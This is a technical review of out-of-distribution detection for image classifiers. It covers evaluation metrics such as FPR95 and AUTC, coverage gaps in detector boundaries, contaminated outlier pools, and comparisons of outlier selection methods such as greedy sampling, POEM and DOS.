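| Feature group | Accepted by detector A | Accepted by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (2%) | 50 (25%) |
| 2 | 10 (5%) | 50 (25%) |
| 3 | 16 (8%) | 50 (25%) |
| 4 | 40 (20%) | 50 (25%) |
| 5 | 90 (45%) | 50 (25%) |
| 6 | 140 (70%) | 50 (25%) |
| All | 300 (25%) | 300 (25%) |

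Both detectors have an FPR95 of 25%, but only detector A's pattern suggests a gap in coverage. Chance can't explain that pattern. If the true rate were 25% in every group, about 95% of the counts would fall between 38 and 62.

The difference matters in use because nobody knows the mix of OOD inputs in advance. Detector A would accept 70% of them if they all resembled group 6 and 2% if they all resembled group 1, while detector B would accept 25% in either case.

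Detector A's pattern only suggests poor coverage, because group 6 might instead resemble the ID data more than the other groups do. Comparing groups at a similar distance from the ID data helps separate these explanations. If the detector rejects a group that had many training outliers nearby but accepts as ID one that had few, poor coverage is the likelier explanation. Retraining the detector with one group of outliers held out is a firmer test.

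An even pattern across the groups doesn't rule out a gap either. Suppose the six groups differ in subject, a quarter of the images in each are blurred, and detector B accepts every blurred image and nothing else. It would then accept 50 images from each group, even though its boundary had one wide gap. The last step of the procedure is therefore to look at the accepted inputs.

Jiang and colleagues' FPR95 figures for each test set show this effect in real detectors. With the web-image pool, detectors trained using greedy sampling accepted on average about ten percentage points more OOD inputs than those trained using random sampling. The difference was 22 points on the shrunken LSUN scenes and 21 on iSUN, but no more than 8 on any other test set, and less than 1 on house numbers. It was only 8 points on the cropped LSUN scenes, which come from the same collection as the shrunken ones, so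 the weakness seems to depend more on how the photographs were prepared than on their subject.

It also helps to compare the detector with the same network trained without outliers. That network, scored by its top softmax probability, accepted between 79% and 87% of each test set, so the unevenness appeared with outlier training. Greedy sampling cut the acceptance of house numbers from 83% to 28%, but that of iSUN only from 84% to 63%.

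### What the summary figures leave out

An average over test sets can look healthy while one of them fails. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, compared two detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID data. ODIN rescales an ordinary classifier's softmax and slightly alters each input before scoring it. SNGP replaces the classifier's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. (Their scores run the other way, with higher values for OOD inputs, so FPR95 appears in the paper as a false negative rate.)

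| OOD test set | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: FPR95 | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

ODIN's AUROC averages 95.6%, although it accepts half of the house-number images. Neither method uses training outliers, so uneven results across datasets don't prove that someone chose outliers badly.

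Choosing a new threshold for each test set also hides the weakness. With a threshold tuned to house numbers, ODIN wrongly accepts 18.5% of them and wrongly rejects 18.5% of the ID data. That looks much better than 50.9%, but a detector in use has only one threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend using the same threshold for every OOD test set and choosing it from the ID data or a separate validation set.

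They also simulated nine detectors in three rows, with the same AUROC within each row but very different histograms. In the first row, every detector separated ID and OOD data perfectly. One left a wide gap between them, while another left almost none, so a small error in its threshold would have caused many mistakes. In the second row, one detector had an AUROC above 95% but separated the scores very poorly, and FPR95 was the only standard measure that penalised it. FPR95 was also misleading in the third row, where it favoured a detector whose ID scores were spread evenly over the whole range.

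To reward wide separation, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, one curve follows the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected and another the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, so lower is better. For scores between 0 and 1, with higher meaning more like ID data, the first area is one minus the mean ID score and the second is the mean OOD score. It follows that

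$$\text{AUTC}=\frac{1-(\text{mean ID score}-\text{mean OOD score})}{2}$$

The difference in brackets is Wan and colleagues' separability margin, so AUTC misses the same gaps as the margin does. In the earlier example, where 30% of the OOD inputs scored as high as the ID data, the margin was 0.63. The AUTC would be 0.185, which looks good because lower is better and guessing gives 0.5.

AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. If all the high scores in the example are exactly 0.9, squaring every score raises the AUTC to about 0.217 without changing any decisions.

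### Different inputs with the same score

A finer histogram can't replace the groups, because inputs of very different kinds can have the same score. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) drew score histograms for detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID data and five families of altered or unfamiliar images: CIFAR-10 images with small adversarial changes, mirrored ones, ones with 20% of the pixels blacked out, butterflies, and handwritten digits.

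Each family's scores shifted away from those of the ID data, but the scores of different families overlapped heavily. The order of the families was similar across detectors, with the adversarial and mirrored images closest to the ID data and the butterflies and digits farther away.

The energy score separated ID data from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.82, but a small network trained to identify the family from that score was right only 43% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 71% when it received the scores of all the standard detectors, so the scores together contain information that any one of them lacks.

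The same paper proves that a single score is not enough. Suppose that many different inputs share each score in some range. Shifting probability from some of these inputs to others with the same score changes the distribution of inputs but not the histogram. At least two different distributions can therefore have exactly the same histogram as the ID data, and no test based on the score alone can separate them.

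The proof doesn't show how often such cases occur in practice. The experiments support recording where each input came from, but they are not evidence about coverage gaps because they did not vary the training outliers. Three of the families also aren't OOD in the sense of falling outside the trained classes, since an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A detector that accepts mirrored images may therefore be working as intended.

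### Gaps that follow the training outliers

If poor coverage causes the overlap, a detector should reject OOD inputs that resemble its training outliers and accept those that don't. Li and colleagues show this pattern in a small experiment. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and added an absent category trained on cups and skyscrapers as outliers. When tested on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, the network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

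The experiment doesn't fully separate coverage from closeness. Hamsters and mice are unlike the outliers but similar to porcupines, so they might have been difficult even with better coverage. Li and colleagues used a language model to measure similarity between the class names, which may not match how similarly the network represents the images.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and natural photographs as outliers, outlier exposure improved detection on most of the test sets but not on handwritten digits. The digits don't resemble the ID data, so closeness is unlikely to explain the result. Li and colleagues suggest that the digits differ too much from the photographs used in training.

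### When ID and OOD data overlap

Sometimes no choice of training outliers can remove the overlap. Suppose the ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the OOD data follow a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The best possible detector that accepts 95% of the ID data rejects everything above 1.645, so it accepts 36% of the OOD data. Even unlimited training outliers from the OOD distribution would not lower that percentage.

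Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study when a detector trained only on in-distribution (ID) examples can learn to make almost no errors. This depends partly on the supports of the ID and OOD distributions, the regions where their data can occur. Earlier work had shown that zero error is generally impossible if the supports overlap.

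Garov and Chaudhuri prove that separate supports aren't enough either. Any finite set of ID examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions, and no single detector works for all of them. Some further assumptions make *uniform* learning possible, where one number of examples is enough for every permitted pair of distributions, while others allow only *non-uniform* learning, where the number needed depends on the pair.

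| Assumption, in addition to separate supports | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| The supports are more than a fixed distance apart | Possible | Possible if the ID support has a limited diameter |
| The ID density, or the OOD density, changes smoothly at a limited rate | Possible | Possible if the ID support has a limited diameter |
| The ID support is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
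| The ID support is convex and the ID data have a density | Possible | Impossible, even if the ID support has a limited diameter |

We can interpret the second row by assuming that every OOD input lies more than a distance $\tau$ from the ID support. A detector can then safely accept everything within $\tau$ of an ID example and reject the rest. With enough ID examples, this boundary is tight on every side, and it needs no outliers. But in image space, this would require an enormous number of examples, and nobody knows $\tau$.

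These theorems don't cover training with outliers, but they help to separate two problems. The first is overlap between the ID and OOD data, which leaves some error even with complete knowledge of both. The second, which includes coverage gaps, arises when the data don't overlap but the ID examples don't determine the boundary. Outliers can then supply the missing information.

One can tell the two apart by training a new classifier on labelled examples of both the ID data and the suspicious OOD group, then testing it on fresh examples. Li and colleagues use such an "oracle", a linear classifier on an existing network's features. If the oracle succeeds where the detector fails, the features contain the difference but the detector doesn't use it. A coverage gap could explain this, but so could a poor scoring rule.

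If the linear oracle fails, the features themselves may overlap. Li and colleagues found that the oracle made some errors with every ImageNet classifier they tested. Even with features from the largest, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, its error exceeded 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of photographs from unfamiliar classes. They call this error irreducible, but the term applies only to methods that leave the network's features unchanged. Even with the same features, a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one misses.

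Inputs can be distinct even when their features overlap. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified them with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs coincided almost completely with those for cats, and a detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of only 0.537. Yet people easily tell cats from dogs. The network hadn't learned the difference because its training didn't require it to, as it would have if the training outliers had included dogs. So when the linear oracle fails, the next step is to train a whole network on both groups. There is good evidence that the inputs overlap only if that fails too.

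Changing the pool of training outliers is an easier way to check whether the overlap is avoidable. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a detector trained with random web images as outliers accepted 54.9% of the Places365 scenes. With ImageNet pictures as the pool and the same loss, the figure fell to 23.9%. At least 31 of the 55 percentage points therefore came from the training outliers and not from unavoidable overlap with the ID data, CIFAR-100, which has classes such as forests, mountains and bridges.

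The problem may also lie in the test set. Li and colleagues include a language model trained on Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They treat a similar dataset, SNLI, as OOD, and the model accepts more than 95% of it. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so its sentence pairs belong to the classes the model was trained on, and a good detector should accept roughly that share.

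### ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong

Low-scoring ID inputs can also cause overlap. The 5% of ID inputs with the lowest scores set the threshold, and many of them may be hard to classify. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 250 of 1,000 ID inputs, a typical rate for CIFAR-100, and the 50 lowest-scoring inputs are all among those 250. The 750 inputs it classifies correctly then don't affect the threshold.

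LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, measured the effect for four detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID data. FPR95 ranged from 11% to 37% when they compared OOD inputs only with correctly classified ID inputs, and from 39% to 85% when they compared OOD inputs only with misclassified ID inputs. The threshold in each comparison has to accept 95% of the ID inputs used, and for the misclassified inputs this requires a lower threshold, which many more OOD inputs pass.

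None of these detectors trained on outliers, so the effect may be larger or smaller for those that do. But any score that falls when a classifier is unsure has the same weakness, because an input can be confusing without being unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found this with ImageNet photographs that fit several labels, such as those with more than one object. Logit-based scores separated these in-distribution photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

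Splitting the ID histogram into correctly classified and misclassified inputs helps show whether ID errors are the cause. If misclassified inputs make up most of the low tail, the next step is to set a new threshold using only the correctly classified inputs and recount the accepted OOD inputs. If ID errors are the cause, the counts should fall in most or all of the groups. OOD inputs that come through an opening score like typical ID inputs, so a somewhat higher threshold removes few of them.

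The second threshold is only for diagnosis. A detector in use can't identify the inputs its classifier has got wrong, so the FPR95 for correctly classified inputs would overstate its performance.

### ID images in the auxiliary pool

Outlier pools collected from the web often contain images of the ID classes, and removing them by hand is expensive. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that training on such a pool can teach a network the wrong distinction. If cat photographs appear in both the ID data and the outlier pool, the network can't separate them by content, but it can still reduce its loss by using superficial differences between the two datasets. It may then fail on OOD inputs from a new source that lacks those differences.

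The formula for the ideal score shows when contamination also distorts the histogram. Suppose there is one outlier for every ID example, and 10% of the outliers are really ID images. If these images are spread across the classes in the same proportions as the ID data, the ideal score of a typical ID input falls from 1 to about 0.91. The drop is the same for every ID class, so an ideal detector would still rank inputs in the same order.

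Uneven contamination does more damage. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and all the mislabelled images belong to one of them. Images of that class then make up 10% of the ID data and 10% of the outliers, so their ideal score is 0.5, while the other classes stay near 1. Since this class contains more than 5% of the ID data, the threshold has to drop to about 0.5. The detector then accepts any OOD input that scores higher, from any direction.

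This problem shows up as a low tail in the ID histogram, made up mainly of one or two whole classes, including images that would otherwise be easy for the classifier. The highest-scoring images in the pool should also include recognisable members of those classes.

Greedy sampling makes contamination worse because ID images are likely to be among the highest-scoring images in the pool. Chen and colleagues kept a quarter of their candidates in each epoch. If 1% of the candidates were ID images and greedy sampling kept all of them, ID images would make up 4% of the training outliers.

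Peng and colleagues clean the pool during training by dividing it into three parts. After a warm-up, they set two cut-offs from the energy scores of the labelled ID data. Pool images that score above the upper cut-off join the ID training data, with the network's prediction as their label. Those below the lower cut-off serve as outliers, and the method leaves out the rest. Earlier methods sorted every pool image into one of two sets, so early mistakes could carry over into later rounds.

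The three-way split avoids many doubtful labels, but it is risky for a detector with a coverage gap. Unfamiliar pool images on the open side of the boundary also score high, so the method could add them to the ID data and teach the network to keep that side open. Someone should therefore look at the highest-scoring pool images before relying on such a rule. Images of the trained classes among them indicate contamination, while many unfamiliar images of one kind indicate a coverage gap.

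## Choosing training outliers from a large pool

A detector trains on only a small part of its auxiliary pool, so the selection rule largely determines which sides of the ID data have training outliers. The simplest rule is a random draw. Other rules use the current model to select outliers that score high, lie near the boundary or differ from one another. They usually repeat the selection every epoch or batch, because the outliers that are hard to tell from ID data change as the model learns.

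### Random draws

A random sample has roughly the same mix of images as the pool. If 1% of the pool is aerial photographs, a batch of 64 random outliers has a 53% chance of containing none, but an epoch of 50,000 draws contains about 500. Random sampling therefore seldom misses a fairly common kind of image over a whole epoch. It also takes almost no computation and doesn't depend on the scores of a partly trained model.

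Random sampling supplies too few of the rare images that lie close to the ID data. If one pool image in 10,000 lies just outside a particular part of the ID data, 50,000 random draws supply about five of them, and most of the training uses outliers that the network already rejects.

### Greedy sampling with an offset

The greedy procedure of Chen and colleagues includes a setting that lets it skip the very hardest outliers. Each epoch has four steps:

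1. Draw $N$ candidates from the pool at random.
2. Score them with the current model and sort them from most to least like ID data.
3. Skip the first $qN$ candidates and keep the next $n$.
4. Train for one epoch on the ID data and the kept outliers, using the absent-category loss.

With ordinary training, the method is called NTOM. The ATOM version also slightly alters half of the outliers in each batch to make the model as likely as possible to classify them as ID data.

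In the CIFAR experiments, $N$ was 400,000 and $n$ was 100,000, so an offset of $q=0$ keeps the hardest quarter of the candidates and $q=0.75$ keeps the easiest quarter. Chen and colleagues needed an offset because the Tiny Images pool contains near-copies of CIFAR images, which score highest. The table gives ATOM's average FPR95 on six test sets. The last row shows random selection under the same training.

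| Outliers kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter ($q=0$) | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| Next quarter after skipping the hardest eighth ($q=0.125$) | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| Next quarter after skipping the hardest quarter ($q=0.25$) | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| Next quarter after skipping the hardest half ($q=0.5$) | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Easiest quarter ($q=0.75$) | 5.4% | 38.6% |
| Random | 2.7% | 51.5% |

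The CIFAR-10 results fit the usual argument that hard outliers, except the very hardest, are the most useful. But on CIFAR-100, even the easiest quarter did better than a random sample, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Near-copies of ID images may have harmed the random sample, but the hardest quarter should contain the most of them and still did better than random.

Chen and colleagues chose the offset on separate validation data, which gave 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100, so their main CIFAR-100 result comes from a "greedy" method that discards the hardest half of its candidates. When the pool was shrunken ImageNet pictures, which include far fewer near-copies, $q=0$ worked best for every ID dataset they tried, so the right offset depends on how clean the pool is.

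### What the theory of hard outliers assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem that supports selecting hard outliers. They assume the ID data follow a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with centre $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. The detector accepts everything inside a ball, so it only has to learn the ball's centre and radius. OOD inputs may come from almost anywhere outside a somewhat larger ball, and $\gamma$ measures the gap between the two balls.

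The number of ID examples needed to place the ball accurately grows as $d/\gamma^2$ without outliers and, ignoring logarithmic factors, as $d/\gamma^4$ with informative outliers. For $\gamma=d^{1/8}$, the requirement falls from $d^{3/4}$ to $d^{1/2}$. In 10,000 dimensions, that is from about 1,000 examples to about 100, ignoring constants.

The theorem's pool consists mostly of easy outliers far from the ID data, with a small share of informative outliers and an equally small share of stray ID examples. The selection rule estimates the centre of the ID data and keeps only the pool examples whose distance from that centre falls between two limits. This removes both the easy outliers and the stray ID examples.

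But the theorem also assumes that the informative outliers surround the ID data, lying on a sphere around $\mu$ with a density that is everywhere at least $\eta$ times that of a uniform distribution. The number of pool examples needed grows as $1/\eta^2$, so halving the density where the outliers are sparsest quadruples the number needed. If one side of the sphere has no outliers, $\eta$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

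Two other features of the model rule out an uneven boundary. It selects outliers by distance, which treats all directions alike, and it uses a ball, which can't be open on one side. A neural network that keeps its highest-scoring outliers has neither feature. So the theorem supports training on hard outliers from every side, but it provides little evidence about training on the hardest ones regardless of where they lie.

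### Trying a different boundary each epoch

If the current model is wrong about part of the pool, a rule that follows its scores may keep missing that part. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, address this with Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance using what a model has learned against exploring what it hasn't. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries and draws a new one each epoch:

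1. Draw the weights $w$ of a linear boundary from the distribution.
2. Draw candidates from the pool and give each the boundary score $-|w^\top\phi(x)|$, where $\phi(x)$ is the input's feature vector in the network's second-to-last layer.
3. Keep the candidates with the highest boundary scores and train for one epoch with the energy loss.
4. Update the distribution using recently stored features of ID data and outliers.

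The boundary score is zero on the boundary and negative on both sides, so the method, unlike greedy sampling with no offset, skips images that very strongly resemble ID data.

The update is Bayesian linear regression. If the columns of $\Phi$ are the stored feature vectors and $y$ holds their target outputs, the new distribution is

$$w\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}A^{-1}\Phi y,\;A^{-1}\right),\qquad A=\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi\Phi^\top+\Sigma^{-1}$$

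where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $w$ before any data and $\sigma^2$ is now the assumed noise in the targets. The boundary is uncertain in directions where the stored features contain little information.

In a two-dimensional example with $\sigma=1$ and $\Sigma=I$, the 100 stored examples are outliers at (4,0) with target 3 and ID data at (−4,0) with target −3. The first weight is then about 0.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.025. The examples give no information about the second weight, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A pool image at (4,0) gets a boundary score close to −3 in every draw. An image at (0,4), on a side without outliers, gets $-4|w_2|$, which is above −3 in about 55% of draws, so the method ranks it higher in more than half of the epochs.

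This variety arises between epochs. Within one epoch, the method ranks every candidate against the same flat boundary, so it can choose thousands of similar images that lie close to the boundary. As with repeated greedy selection, the benefit depends on the network retaining what it learned from earlier choices.

Ming and colleagues report that their method achieves relative reductions in FPR95 of 42.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.2% on CIFAR-100 compared with greedy sampling. Their method uses the energy loss and greedy sampling uses the absent-category loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

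### Weighting outliers by their closeness to the boundary

Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the cut-off with weights. Their method, Hopfield Boosting, borrows from boosting, a technique that trains repeatedly on the examples that a classifier finds difficult. It compares the features of each pool image with those of 50,000 stored ID images and 50,000 stored pool images, and from these similarities it estimates the probability $p$ that the image is ID. The paper expresses the resulting weights through an energy function, but they simplify to

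$$\text{weight}(x)\propto p(x)\,\big(1-p(x)\big)$$

An image with $p=0.5$ has a weight of 0.25. One with $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$ has a weight of about 0.01, so the method draws it 25 times less often. The low weight at $p=0.99$ gives some protection against ID images in the pool. After each epoch, the method recomputes the weights for 500,000 images, about 40% of the ImageNet pool, and sets the others to zero.

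Every image with a positive weight can still appear in a batch, so this selection is less strict than a greedy cut-off. However, it doesn't correct for clustering. If 900 of 1,000 images near the boundary show the same kind of scene, about 90% of the draws from that group will show it too.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the weights separately on CIFAR-10 by replacing them with random sampling and leaving everything else unchanged. The average FPR95 rose from 0.92% to 1.46%, and on Places365, the hardest test set, it rose from 4.3% to 6.2%. The weights helped, but most of the method's lead over POEM comes from other parts of the method. Even with random sampling, its average was lower than the 2.28% that Hofmann and colleagues measured for POEM.

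### One outlier from each cluster

None of these methods directly prevents similar outliers from being selected together. DOS, the method of Jiang and colleagues, does so by allowing only one outlier from each cluster of similar candidates. It makes a new selection for every training batch:

1. At the start of each epoch, draw candidates from the pool and divide them among the batches.
2. Score the batch's candidates with the current model, and scale their feature vectors to length one.
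3. Use K-means to group the candidates into as many clusters as there are ID examples in the batch.
4. Take the highest-scoring outlier from each cluster.
5. Train on the ID examples and these outliers with the absent-category loss.

The batches contained 64 ID examples, so CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images make about 782 batches. If a pool of 300,000 candidate images is split among them, each batch gets about 384 candidates, or six per cluster. Suppose 100 of the 384 are pictures of screens and the model scores them above everything else. Greedy sampling with no offset would fill all 64 places with screens. If the screens fall into 15 clusters, DOS would take at most 15 of them.

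Jiang and colleagues checked that DOS produced this mixture of variety and difficulty. Its outliers scored about as high as those from greedy sampling and were much more spread out, according to an index that compares distances between clusters with distances within them.

DOS still depends on the pool. K-means tends to place more cluster centres where there are more images, so DOS tends to select more images of common kinds than of rare ones. A kind that makes up one image in 10,000 will be missing from most batches of 384. Because DOS has no offset, it can also select a near-copy of an ID image from a cluster, although that image takes only one of the 64 places.

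### What DOS achieved in 2023

Jiang and colleagues compared sampling rules using CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and two outlier pools: TI-300K, which contains 300,000 web images, and a larger collection of downsampled ImageNet images. DOS had the lowest average FPR95 with both pools.

| Selection rule | Loss | TI-300K | ImageNet pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Absent category | 39.9% | 7.6% |
| Greedy (NTOM) | Absent category | 50.2% | 8.0% |
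| DOS | Absent category | 24.4% | 3.2% |
| Random | Energy | 37.7% | 9.4% |
| Greedy (NTOM) | Energy | 84.7% | not reported |
| POEM | Energy | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| DOS | Energy | 29.4% | not reported |

The comparisons within each loss are the most informative. DOS beat random sampling by 15.5 percentage points with the absent-category loss and by 8.3 points with the energy loss. Across three runs, its standard deviation was 1.36 points with TI-300K and 0.15 points with the ImageNet pool, so chance is unlikely to explain these gains. Classification accuracy with TI-300K was 75.5%, compared with 75.6% for a network trained without outliers.

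The greedy results are harder to interpret because Jiang and colleagues ran the competing methods with default parameters. If the defaults include Chen and colleagues' offset of 0.5 for CIFAR-100, the greedy detector wasn't training on the hardest outliers.

Much of DOS's advantage comes from two of the six test sets. With TI-300K and the same loss, replacing random sampling with DOS cut FPR95 from 38.1% to 8.2% on the shrunken LSUN scenes and from 42.2% to 10.3% on iSUN. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the shrunken LSUN images contain traces of resizing that can make results misleading, and they suspect the same of iSUN. Without these two sets, average FPR95 is 31.9% for DOS, 39.7% for random sampling and 44.6% for greedy sampling. The order stays the same, but DOS's lead over random sampling halves to about eight percentage points.

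On Places365, DOS did worse than random sampling with the TI-300K pool, accepting 59.6% of the scenes compared with 54.9%, though their AUROCs were almost the same at 88.6% and 88.7%. DOS may have done worse because limiting each cluster to one outlier reduces the number of scenes in training if scenes are common in the pool. With the ImageNet pool, DOS did better than random sampling, accepting 12.7% of the scenes compared with 23.9%.

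Places365 also has a labelling problem. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the Places365 images their CIFAR-10 detector accepted most confidently contained aeroplanes, horses or cars, which are CIFAR-10 classes. Such images raise the FPR95 of every detector, but they don't explain why DOS did worse than random sampling.

DOS also had the lowest average FPR95 in the larger test with ten ImageNet classes as ID data, at 20.7%, compared with 28.5% for random sampling and 52.6% for greedy sampling with the same loss. Random outliers with uniform labels came much closer, at 23.8%. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the pool to a quarter of its size, the FPR95 rose only to 22.0% for DOS but to 66.2% for greedy sampling.

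### Which parts of DOS matter

Detection performance fell steadily as Jiang and colleagues reduced the number of clusters below the batch size. This fits the idea that variety among the chosen outliers helps, because a single cluster would make the method purely greedy.

Feature scaling also matters because K-means groups points by distance, so long feature vectors influence the clusters more than short ones. For example, the raw features (1,0) and (10,0) are 9 units apart, while (1,0) and (0,1) are only 1.4 apart. After scaling to length one, (1,0) and (10,0) coincide, while the distance between (1,0) and (0,1) is unchanged. Jiang and colleagues also tried clustering by softmax probabilities, by raw features, and by features transformed with principal component analysis and whitening, but scaling to length one worked best.

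They compared clustering methods in the setting with ten ImageNet classes.

| Clustering method | Average FPR95 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 20.7% | 4.5 s |
| Spherical K-means | 24.1% | 3.1 s |
| Agglomerative | 38.4% | 0.05 s |
| K-means++ seeding | 48.2% | 2.0 s |

FPR95 varied widely, though AUROC varied only from 95.1% to 96.8%. Clustering alone therefore doesn't guarantee good results, and a poor choice of clustering algorithm can worsen results more than using random sampling instead of DOS.

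Clustering also takes time. With CIFAR-100 and TI-300K, it took 0.046 of the 0.384 seconds per batch, or 12% of the training time. That figure doesn't carry over to larger problems such as the ImageNet setting, where the time was 4.5 seconds per batch. Jiang and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for the extra time. On CIFAR-100 with TI-300K, DOS reached nearly its best AUROC early in training, well ahead of random and greedy sampling.

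The choice of outliers mattered less for a network already pretrained on a huge collection. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, which matches images with captions, on the ten ImageNet classes. The average FPR95 was 3.4% with DOS, 5.7% with random sampling and the same loss, and 7.4% with greedy sampling. Random outliers with uniform labels gave 4.1%. Without any outliers, the best of four scoring methods had an FPR95 of 9.5%. Training with outliers still helped CLIP, but DOS's lead over random sampling shrank from nearly eight points to about two.

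### Measuring diversity

The diversity measure of Jiang and colleagues averages the nearest-neighbour distances $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of the $K$ chosen outliers:

$$\text{diversity}=\frac{r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_K}{K}$$

A set counts as diverse if this average reaches a required level. The definition does not specify the level or the distance measure, and changing the measure can reverse which of two sets is more diverse. Suppose the ID data are centred at (0,0). With Euclidean distance, four outliers at (4,0), (−4,0), (0,4) and (0,−4) have a diversity of about 5.7. Four outliers at (4,0), (10,0), (16,0) and (22,0) have a diversity of 6, even though they are all on one side of the ID data. If every vector is first scaled to length one, the first set has a diversity of about 1.4 and the second has a diversity of 0.

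Scaling therefore makes the measure respond to direction, which matters for an open side. But it measures direction from the origin of the feature space, where the ID data usually aren't centred. For example, in networks whose last features come from ReLU units, no feature is negative.

Measured diversity also depends on the network that supplies the features. If the network represents cats and dogs in the same way, a set containing both will look repetitive. DOS uses features from the network being trained, which change from batch to batch, so diversity values from different stages of training aren't comparable. Values for sets of different sizes aren't comparable either, because nearest neighbours get closer as a set grows.

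A related approach selects examples that cover the whole pool. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), which deals with choosing images for people to label, describes a rule called K-centre greedy. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of images already chosen and $d$ is the distance between two images, each new choice is the image farthest from its nearest neighbour in $\mathcal{S}$:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x_i\notin\mathcal{S}}\;\min_{x\in\mathcal{S}}d(x,x_i)$$

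This rule would quickly reach sparse parts of an outlier pool, but it would choose many unusual samples far from the ID data. K-means++ seeding, a related randomised method, performed worst in the table of clustering methods. That hints that spreading outliers as far apart as possible works less well than grouping similar ones and taking the hardest from each group.

### Adding easy outliers to the hard ones

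*Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues, 2024) changes DOS's last selection step. Like DOS, its GReg+ method scales the features and forms one cluster for each ID example in the batch. It then takes two outliers from each cluster: the one with the lowest energy, which looks most like ID data, and the one with the highest energy, which is already easy to reject.

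The energy loss is zero for outliers already above its margin, so GReg+ uses these easy outliers in a second loss term. This term keeps the score from changing abruptly around inputs the detector already handles correctly.

With CIFAR-100 as ID data and TI-300K as the pool, GReg+ had an average FPR95 of 30.6%. Without the extra loss term, its average was 31.8%, compared with 34.9% for DOS in the same experiments. The three-point difference between the last two can't be credited to the easy outliers, because the methods also used different losses.

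Sharifi and colleagues also varied the number of clusters. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 59.0% with 16 clusters to 46.4% with 32 and 30.6% with 64. If each cluster always supplies two outliers, the number of outliers also rose fourfold, which could account for some of the gain. More clusters didn't help on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 was 9.9% with 16 clusters, 12.1% with 32 and 11.3% with 64.

The version without clustering scored 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and 56.3% on CIFAR-100. Clustering therefore seems to harm results on CIFAR-10 and greatly help on CIFAR-100, but this comparison mixes the effect of clustering with that of a different training schedule. Sharifi and colleagues trained the clustered versions from scratch for 60 epochs, while the two scores without clustering match those of a detector they fine-tuned for 20 epochs from an existing classifier.

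### Reruns by other groups

DOS's advantage varies considerably when other researchers run it. The table gives average FPR95 in four settings. The detectors trained on randomly chosen outliers use uniform labels or the energy loss, while DOS normally uses the absent-category loss, so no column isolates the effect of DOS's selection rule.

| Setting | Random, uniform labels | Random, energy | POEM | DOS |
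|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, TI-300K (Sharifi and colleagues) | 60.5% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 34.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes (Sharifi and colleagues) | 55.1% | 45.2% | not reported | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet pool (Hofmann and colleagues) | 5.8% | 3.7% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes (Hofmann and colleagues) | 60.2% | 51.6% | 50.7% | 54.7% |

The first row supports the original finding, since DOS leads by more than 24 points. But its FPR95 is ten points higher than the 24.4% that Jiang and colleagues reported with the same type of network, pool and test sets. The gap is larger for random sampling with the energy loss, which has an FPR95 of 64.4% here and 37.7% in their results. Training details can evidently change the results as much as the selection rule does.

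In the two ImageNet settings, random outliers with the energy loss gave a lower FPR95 than DOS. With ten classes, however, DOS had a higher AUROC (92.0% versus 88.6%), so the ranking there depends on the measure. With all 1,000 classes, POEM had a small lead over random sampling, and both used the energy loss, which also suggests that selection had little effect there.

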